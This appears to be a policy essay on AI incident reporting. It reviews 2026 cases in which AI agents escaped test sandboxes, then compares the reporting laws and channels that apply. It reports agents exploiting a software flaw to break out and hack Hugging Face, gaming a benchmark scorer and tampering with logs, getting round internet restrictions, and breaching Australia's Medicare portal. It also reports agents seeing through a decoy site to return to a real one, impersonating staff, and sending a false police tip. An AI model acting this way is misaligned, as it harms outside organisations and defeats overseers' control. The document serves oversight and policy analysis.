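The agents had escaped OpenAI's sandboxes by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, so other companies that used it might have been exposed too. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the flaw and worked with the maker on a fix. OpenAI also let Hugging Face's staff use its models to improve Hugging Face's security. None of this required a new institution, since software companies already expect to receive reports of security flaws.

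The earliest warnings came from inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report records that agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May, then compromised it in early July and caused an outage. The company later acknowledged that some early signs should have triggered a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). An OpenAI engineer might have reported the May activity to an outside recipient, if one had existed and the engineer had thought the activity important. But only OpenAI could have stopped its agents from using Artifactory. As with the helicopter route in Washington, the organisation that could remove the hazard already had evidence of it.

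### What METR could investigate

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym problem. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

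In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters in practice because locking away the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to find the scoring method.

The investigators could say much less about how OpenAI had handled the warnings. OpenAI set the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, which left out the signs from May. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope, as was a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running models.

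After the Washington collision, the NTSB could ask FAA officials about the controllers' proposals and why nobody had acted on them. METR had no comparable opportunity at OpenAI. It had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

OpenAI also reported the break-in to the European Union's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

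### Traces on other people's websites

Earlier in the year, before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a swarm of them had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, later found more rogue agent activity in records from urlquery.net, a security service that scans web pages for its users. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had been using the service to get around restrictions on their internet access since at least March 6. They had also tried to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico on May 25–26, the website Data USA on May 28, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on June 20–21.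 The researchers linked at least some of this activity to swarms that others had already attributed to OpenAI.

As in aviation before the 1974 crash, nobody was comparing what different organisations had seen. A university that notices a strange burst of requests has little reason to connect it with a wiki in Germany. If several of these organisations had sent their logs to the same recipient, an analyst might have seen by early June that agents were roaming the internet, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This is probably the 2026 case in which an outside recipient could have gained the most time.

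The gain is uncertain, though, because some of the targets may not have noticed anything, and Cable and colleagues searched the records after the attack on Hugging Face had shown what to look for. Outsiders also struggle to identify the agents. In an October case on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, agents may have been searching historical newspapers through the same scanning service, but the page lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

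### A month's wait, then a public inbox

On June 19 OpenAI had an agent researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

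OpenAI had logged the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first saw the message at 2:12 the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. On September 14 they began testing whether the flaw was real, and they confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email.

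The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to log the incident and at least 29 more to write to anyone in Australia. The remaining nine days passed inside the Australian government.

An outside recipient would have helped most with the last nine days. In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability", so the agency's technical staff checked it before passing it up, as they would any such tip. But OpenAI also said in the email that one of its models had already used the flaw to read program files and create a small test file on the server. A recipient used to AI incidents would probably have seen at once that this was more than a routine flaw report, and might have known whom to call.

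During the 29 days, OpenAI knew which agency its agent had entered, but it waited because it wanted to finish its own investigation. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company that wants to be certain before it speaks would also delay a report to an outside recipient, unless the recipient made clear that it wanted early and incomplete reports. No recipient could have shortened the first 54 days without evidence from a source other than OpenAI. The attempt that Transluce traced to June 20–21 targeted the same institute, but it came a day or two after the Medicare breach and may have been a separate event.

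The agency that received the warning was also the victim, so the government had its own interest in when the breach became public. In the released messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on September 24, Australian time. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage.

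In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response. It also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). On October 6 its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A promise to investigate faster would address only part of the problem, since the next agency may also have only a general inbox.

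### The three companies Gemini entered

In May the security firm Irregular tested Google's Gemini models in a hacking exercise. Someone had apparently configured the test badly, so the models reached the open internet and broke into three real companies' servers, but they reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Google itself learned of the incident only at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and decided that it did not need to tell the public. It confirmed the incident in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) says Google kept it quiet "for months", which is a little harsh, since Google had known for about seven weeks. The longer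 delay, from May to the end of July, came before Google knew.

An outside firm had run the test, so the developer relied on someone else to tell it what its model had done. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how a mistake of this kind can go unnoticed. For one evaluation, engineers invented a company as the target. The name matched a real but little-known web domain, and the evaluation had internet access. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models targeted the real domain. Irregular says it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but that its initial review missed this match.

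Google had an arguable case for staying silent. No US federal law clearly required a report, the models seem to have taken nothing, and publicity might have embarrassed three companies that had done nothing wrong. But those companies needed to know so that they could close off the way the models got in, and it is unclear when they learned of it. Other developers and testing firms also needed to know, because the same exercise, or the same kind of mistake, could lead another model to enter someone else's network.

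Anthropic handled a similar problem more openly. On July 30, around the time Google was learning of its own case, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, and says the company notified everyone affected. One evaluation partner, which Anthropic does not name, had built all the tests involved. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access.

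Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August because, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. METR had not yet drawn any conclusions. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In the Gemini incident, an outside recipient would have been most useful to Irregular's other clients, if any were running the same exercise. A testing firm may hesitate to tell one client about another client's model. It could more easily tell a neutral body that an exercise was unsafe, and the body could warn every laboratory without mentioning Gemini. NASA's aviation alerts work similarly. But the warning could not have gone out until someone at Irregular realised that the models had left the simulation.

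### Epoch AI and the firm that tested on its website

In October, Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models for signs of misaligned behaviour, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data and tests on AI progress, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title.

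Trajectory then redirected the agents to a copy of the site on its own computers. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the IP address of the real site and returned to that site. This happened twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in all and says the agents accessed no private data.

Trajectory evidently knew about the problem before the agents returned, because it had moved them to a copy. In its public account, Trajectory admits to a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. A neutral recipient could not have filled in for the manager, but a message to Epoch after the first event might have helped more, since Epoch could have blocked the traffic or watched for its return.

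Both organisations published their accounts on November 13. Epoch's included three minimum standards for firms that run such evaluations:

1. Get informed consent before testing.
2. Actively monitor the agents during the test.
3. Report fully afterwards.

The first standard would have suited this case well. Agents looking for the answers to Epoch's benchmarks were likely to try Epoch's website, so Trajectory could have asked for Epoch's consent in advance and agreed on a person to call. Consent would not have protected the company whose domain Irregular accidentally used, because nobody at Irregular knew the company existed. It would not have helped Services Australia either, unless OpenAI had foreseen that a question about medical spending would lead its agent there. Monitoring covers those cases better, though someone has to watch closely enough to intervene while the agents are still running.

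Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish, and that this achieved more than any bill before a parliament. He concedes that two reports are little evidence for the claim and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The mechanism is plausible, and CERT/CC relies on something similar when it tells vendors that a reporter is free to publish. But Epoch studies AI and has an audience. A small business whose website received the same visits might have mistaken them for ordinary hacking attempts, and few people would have read any account it published.

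The two reports reached other evaluators about a month after the events. That was probably soon enough for most of them, and an intermediary probably would not have improved much on it. The developers of the models had more reason to want the reports quickly, because their agents had recognised a decoy and escaped from it.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to find and report the false tip.

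Nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Police routinely take tips from strangers, and a detective could find that a tip was false without suspecting an AI model. The department would then have had nothing to report to an outside recipient except another bad tip. Only a search of Anthropic's own records could connect the tip to a test.

The State Department received 20 incomplete visa applications from an Anthropic model in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the department said it had processed none of the applications. For incidents like these, developers would gain more time by searching for outgoing messages every day than by having a new place to send reports.

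### When direct contact was enough

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident on July 25–28, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm.

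AISI's *Incident Report* was public by August 5, eight days after the activity ended. Before publishing, AISI contacted GitHub, and as a result the traces the agents had left were removed and the affected users were notified. An intermediary would only have added a step, because AISI had found the problem quickly and knew which company to approach, and GitHub could reach its own users.

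## Official channels for AI incident reports

Several governments already require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the public learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents through other channels. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, attributes the disclosures to independent researchers, the developers themselves, the breached companies and government testers. The reporting laws mostly concern deaths, injuries and large-scale damage, none of which the agents are known to have caused. The laws also give outsiders few ways to report and require little of the officials who receive their reports.

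### What developers must report

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
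| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | The same as Article 55 | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |

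California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, recognises four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
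- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

Developers send these reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the 24-hour cases, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue face a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

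California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI. The break-in is not known to have hurt anyone or caused damage anywhere near a billion dollars, so under the definition only the fourth category could apply. Whether it does is less clear. The agents had tried to trick the system that scored their test and to tamper with logs, and the test measured hacking rather than deception. The officials could reasonably have doubted that this showed a greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage, but someone else could argue that 700 agents joining an attack nobody had ordered did. A developer with 15 days to decide could easily get legal support for either reading.

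Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met California's definition. New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition, so their 72-hour limit may make little difference for breakouts.

Even if the incidents had qualified, a deadline that starts at discovery would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI had logged the Australian Medicare breach by August 12, so a 72-hour limit would have expired by August 15 and a 15-day limit by August 27, both at least two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. Neither limit would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. The reports would also have gone to a US state, which would have had no duty to tell Australia.

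### Europe's wider powers and unclear threshold

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible remedies. It is unclear whether this covered the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, though non-binding guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

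The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A developer that signed the code could therefore have promised to report an incident that the Act does not clearly require it to report.

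The AI Office, which found OpenAI's report of the break-in insufficient, can investigate further by demanding documents and testing a model. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can fine the company. These powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, the month after the break-in, so the case is an early test of how the office will use them.

The investigation may lead other developers to send fuller reports, which is presumably what the office wants. Or it may lead them to read the definition more narrowly, because OpenAI came under investigation after reporting an incident it arguably had no duty to report. The FAA had much the same problem with pilots in 1975.

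The European rules also leave gaps after a report arrives. GovAI points out that they do not require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. If the AI Office learned that an exercise built by a testing firm was unsafe, other developers using it would still depend on someone choosing to warn them.

Article 73 has more detailed rules, but they apply to high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. A provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must also inform the provider and the authorities. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

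The option to send an incomplete report addresses the reason OpenAI gave for the Australian delay, which was that its investigation was unfinished. The duty on deployers is also useful, because a hospital or employer may see harm before the developer does. But the EU has been phasing in its high-risk rules later than its rules for general-purpose models, and Article 73 has the same high threshold as Article 55.

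### Channels open to other people

Outsiders have several official routes, most of them narrow.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it accepts | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | Nothing specific; it may review the report |
| EU national authorities (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Take the complaint into account in its supervision |
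| EU AI Office (Article 89) | Companies that build products on someone else's model | Suspected breaches by the model's developer | No set response |
| EU AI Office (Article 90) | The Act's scientific panel of independent experts | Concrete risks at EU level | Nothing specific; it may use its powers to assess the risk |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a model developer | Suspected breaches of the Act | Keep the reporter's identity confidential |

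Of these mechanisms, California's comes closest to a channel that anyone who notices a danger can use. A report includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider may not know the last two. The hospital pharmacist could describe the four missing allergies but could not honestly call them a critical safety incident, because doctors had caught all four.

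SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies. The law does not require it to reply to the person who submitted a report, investigate the incident or warn other developers. This sensibly lets the office ignore baseless reports, but it also means that an outside researcher with good evidence has no right to a reply.

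No official statistics yet show whether the public is using the mechanism. SB 53 requires the office to publish an annual anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. The summary may not show how many reports came from the public if the office combines them with developers' reports.

The law mainly protects people inside the companies. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the companies may not retaliate against employees working on catastrophic risks who report a serious danger. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Outside testers get no comparable protection from being sued or having their accounts closed.

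If the hospital were in Europe, the pharmacist could complain to a national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act. But the complaint would have to give grounds for thinking that someone had broken the Act, and a faulty draft note is not in itself a breach. The authority might also not supervise the model that the note-taking product runs on, even if it supervises the product.

The software firm would have a better-placed recipient, because Article 89 lets it complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. The complaint must describe the facts and identify the provision the firm thinks the developer broke. This is the only European route designed for a company that serves its own customers using a model it cannot inspect. Still, few firms will want to accuse a supplier their product depends on, particularly one that could change its prices or access terms.

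The scientific panel may be more useful for a hazard that does not look like a breach. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An outside researcher could take evidence to a panel member who would understand it. But the Act gives the researcher no right to an answer, and four bad notes in one hospital are unlikely to count as a risk at EU level.

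The AI Office's whistleblower tool, launched in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation at work. This is good protection, but the tool collects accusations of lawbreaking. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents exchanging unexpected messages in May might have been puzzled without suspecting a breach of the Act. That engineer would have needed somewhere to send a learning report, and would probably not have thought of a whistleblower tool.

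### Voluntary reporting in the United States

No federal law generally requires a developer to disclose that a model has behaved dangerously. Merken and Scarcella explain that other laws may apply if the behaviour causes certain kinds of harm. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal information leaks. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that presents its product as safe while concealing known dangers.

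These laws protect investors, consumers and people whose data have leaked. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no reason to contact any of them. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data.

On October 16, 2026, three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NSA and CISA, tried to fill part of this gap with voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited human supervision. It uses the administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

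The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that is not itself a control incident but creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

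These definitions are much wider than California's. Under them, OpenAI might have reported that its agents were using Artifactory to communicate in May, two months before they reached Hugging Face. The definitions also cover actions outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments or messages, so Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications would probably count.

The agencies define a control incident inconsistently. In a press release about the guidance, NSA (2026) defined it as a significant action "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The guidance itself includes an escape that staff stopped before it affected anything outside the building, but a company that relied on the press release might not report one.

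The word "uninstructed" causes a different problem for outsiders. The guidance says that the primary cause of a control incident cannot be actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Usually only someone with the agent's records can check whether this happened. A university under attack knows that something is probing its servers, but cannot tell whether anyone told the agent to do it. A recipient that required reporters to establish this at the start would turn away the reports most likely to reveal an incident the developer had missed.

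The pharmacist's report also falls outside the definition, because software that omits an allergy has done its assigned task badly but has not gone beyond its limits.

### Reports to developers and to Washington

The guidance advises developers to create channels for receiving reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. Without these channels, developers might send such messages to customer support. The channels would help a victim who knows which developer to contact. However, victims often cannot identify the developer, and Hugging Face could not at first.

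The final three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance creates channels for developers to share incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a written report afterwards. These records would be valuable to an outside investigator, but the guidance is voluntary.

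The guidance also recommends working with independent external auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. Larger firms would have more staff for an investigation, but their freedom to investigate would still depend on the contract, since OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood examined.

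NIST plans more work on who should do what, a question the hospital's three suppliers left unanswered. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants. Its November report on the event, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

White House officials have used stronger language. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, President Trump's recently created Super Intelligence Force told developers to report such behaviour and remedy it immediately. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the order a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

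They did not attach a new legal duty to the warning. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, ending around February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites a White House account that members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

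Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is designing the reporting process, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The process is for AI laboratories, so a business hacked by an AI agent would still need to report elsewhere. The Pentagon may be quick to recognise a threat to national security, but it also buys AI systems and may want to exploit some of the capabilities developers report. Even if the process later opened to outsiders, a foreign researcher would have reason to hesitate before sending the Pentagon details of an unrepaired flaw.

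In November the task force apparently moved towards protecting companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says that officials urged federal agencies to give companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents 12 months of limited regulatory liability. The account comes from a software company's news page and gives inconsistent dates for the meeting, so the details may be wrong.

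If it is broadly right, the government is trying something like the FAA's waiver for pilots. But the FAA publishes its conditions, and a separate regulation bars it from using reports made to NASA as evidence. Advice from one group of officials to other agencies offers much less certain protection, and it would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. A company with a serious incident to report might decide that a 12-month promise is too short when a lawsuit could take years.

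Congress provided stronger protection in a law on ordinary cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The law will require covered organisations to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and it generally bars regulators from punishing an organisation based on its report alone. But four years later the duty was still not in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was awaiting White House review on November 10. Once the rule takes effect, a power company might have to report a break-in by an AI agent while the agent's developer has no matching federal duty.

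### Proposals to widen the duties

GovAI makes seven recommendations for the American state laws and the EU regime. Events in 2026 illustrate why each might help.

| Recommendation | A relevant case from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents communicated through Artifactory in May, before the July break-in |
| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The agents that entered outside companies were mostly in tests |
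| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry |
| Make agents easier to trace to their operators | Hugging Face could not at first identify its attacker |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Anthropic found old break-ins by searching stored transcripts |
| Pilot safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports | OpenAI waited to finish its investigation before telling Australia |
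| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | One evaluation partner built all the tests in which Claude models reached real systems |

The last recommendation would change the recipient's work the most, because someone would have to read the developer's plan and return months later to check it. The railways' review teams do this, but California's emergency office does not have to. The recommendation to improve tracing would help victims more than regulators, because a company that can identify an agent's operator can write to that operator directly.

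GovAI uses "safe harbor" to mean an arrangement that would encourage developers to report incidents. It would work more like limited immunity for a company that fears its regulator, and would not protect an outside researcher from the company.

Matias and Zhang (2026) work with the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group that studies how algorithms behave in society. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, they argue that even a better law for frontier developers would miss many dangerous systems. The Act identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training, but an agent's danger also depends on how much it is allowed to do without approval, where it is deployed and which tools it can use.

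Matias and Zhang's main example is a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the original developer cannot monitor every copy. A reporting law that applies only to that developer would then rely on a company that may not know about the incident. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain, which in the hospital case would mean the software firm and the cloud provider as well as the developer.

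They make three further arguments:

- Training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a goal, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and no reliable method yet exists to minimise this.
- Without common standards for incident reports and for the analysis afterwards, companies' disclosures will be unreliable.
- The RAISE Act gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, so the state should make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts of interest.

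The argument about misleading models applies to every channel that relies on a developer's account. If the developer reconstructs an incident by asking the agent what it was doing, the agent's answer may be false. Records of the agent's commands and network traffic are better evidence. Victims hold some of these records, which is a good reason to let them report even after the developer has.

### The case against wider duties

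Companies may become less candid if every report can become evidence against them. Hoefer observes that a useful report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies therefore have an incentive to report late and have a lawyer draft the report. This is a serious objection to a duty to report on its own, but a weaker one to a duty combined with legal protection, which European aviation law already provides.

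Some companies may also overestimate the criminal risk. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. Merken and Scarcella write that prosecutors could still argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A developer that kept running a test after its agents had escaped would face a greater risk of prosecution than one that stopped immediately.

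The number of reports could also overwhelm the recipient. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. A duty to report near misses would add many more reports. An agent searching for a way out of its sandbox might try a thousand times in an afternoon, and a cautious lawyer could treat every attempt as a near miss under the federal definition. The FDA and CERT/CC already struggle to read the reports they receive, and neither New York's new office, DIGIT, nor California's emergency office has shown that it could do better.

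But there would need to be far fewer reports than attempts, because one report could describe the thousand attempts, the control that stopped them and whether the developer had fixed the weakness. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts also suggests that serious break-ins were rarer than the highest guesses, at least at that company.

Extending reporting duties to deployers would place the burden on organisations much less able to bear it. A small clinic has no security team to decide whether its software has caused a reportable incident, and a fine for getting this wrong could make it stop using a helpful product or stop looking for faults. Matias and Zhang's proposal to make reporting easier would help, but someone at the clinic would still have to notice the fault and gather the evidence. Letting the clinic report voluntarily would avoid the fine, but the state would then receive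 reports mostly from deployers with time to spare.

Some members of Congress are willing to impose duties on AI developers. Merken and Scarcella report that one federal bill would require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor calls it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Senators have also considered requiring companies to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. This requirement might encourage better monitoring even if no one filed reports, but it would work only if officials had enough evidence to tell when a company had failed.

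## Design of a channel for AI hazards found outside the developer

The reporting laws of 2026 mostly cover what AI developers must report about themselves. A researcher, hospital or hacked company that finds a hazard can report it through several narrow channels, but in most of them nobody has to reply. The five older systems suggest how to build a better channel.

| Question | Aviation (ASRS) | Railways (C3RS) | VA hospitals | Medical products (MedWatch) | Software (CERT/CC) |
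|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Anyone in aviation | Workers at railroads that have joined | VA staff | Anyone; manufacturers must | Anyone with evidence of a flaw |
| What protects them? | Secrecy, a ban on using the report, a waiver of some penalties | Secrecy, no discipline or federal penalty for qualifying events | Secrecy, a promise not to use the report for discipline | Very little | A coordinator that can hide their name |
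| What stays secret? | Names of people and companies | Names and the review team's discussions | Names of people and hospitals | Little today; many device reports before 2019 | The flaw, usually for 45 days |
| What can the recipient do? | Send alerts | Pass reports to a team that must propose a fix | Pass selected reports to the VA's national centre | Warn, change labels, require studies, request withdrawal | Tell every vendor, then publish |
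| Who pays? | Mostly the FAA | The FRA | The VA | The government and drug companies' fees | Mostly the government |
| What shows that it works? | 21% of replies to alerts credited them with completed action | Derailments fell at three of four pilot sites | No known results; apparently ended | Particular withdrawals and label changes | Particular cases, but no success rate |

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that advocates of a voluntary system for AI more often propose copying the FAA's system than the FDA's. But the aviation, railway and hospital systems mainly collect workers' accounts of their own workplaces, while an AI channel for outsiders would take reports about somebody else's product. CERT/CC and the FDA's MedWatch already take such reports, so they are closer models, although neither protects reporters well.

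### Who should run it

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. Regulators usually ran the mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers ran voluntary ones meant for learning. Few systems tried to combine learning with punishment, because people don't volunteer evidence that they expect will get them fined. A regulator may also avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. These are good reasons not to give the channel to the EU's AI Office or to a state enforcement agency, even though either could do more with a report than NASA can.

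Several American proposals favour a federal agency that does not regulate. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from an AI policy group, recommends NIST because it has no power to punish, already runs the National Vulnerability Database and has close relations with industry. FAS, a science policy organisation, proposes a voluntary federal hub that borrows from NASA's system and the CVE catalogue. NIST would have the technical staff from the start. But in October 2026 it issued its guidance on control incidents jointly with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and a foreign researcher who distrusts the NSA may distrust NIST too. Close relations with industry can also be a weakness. NASA, for example, withheld its pilot survey to protect airlines.

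Industry has offered to run a channel itself. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 100 member companies and organisations, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the exchange would take confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, analyse them without assigning blame, and prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours. Engineers from the affected companies could probably understand a report faster than a government office.

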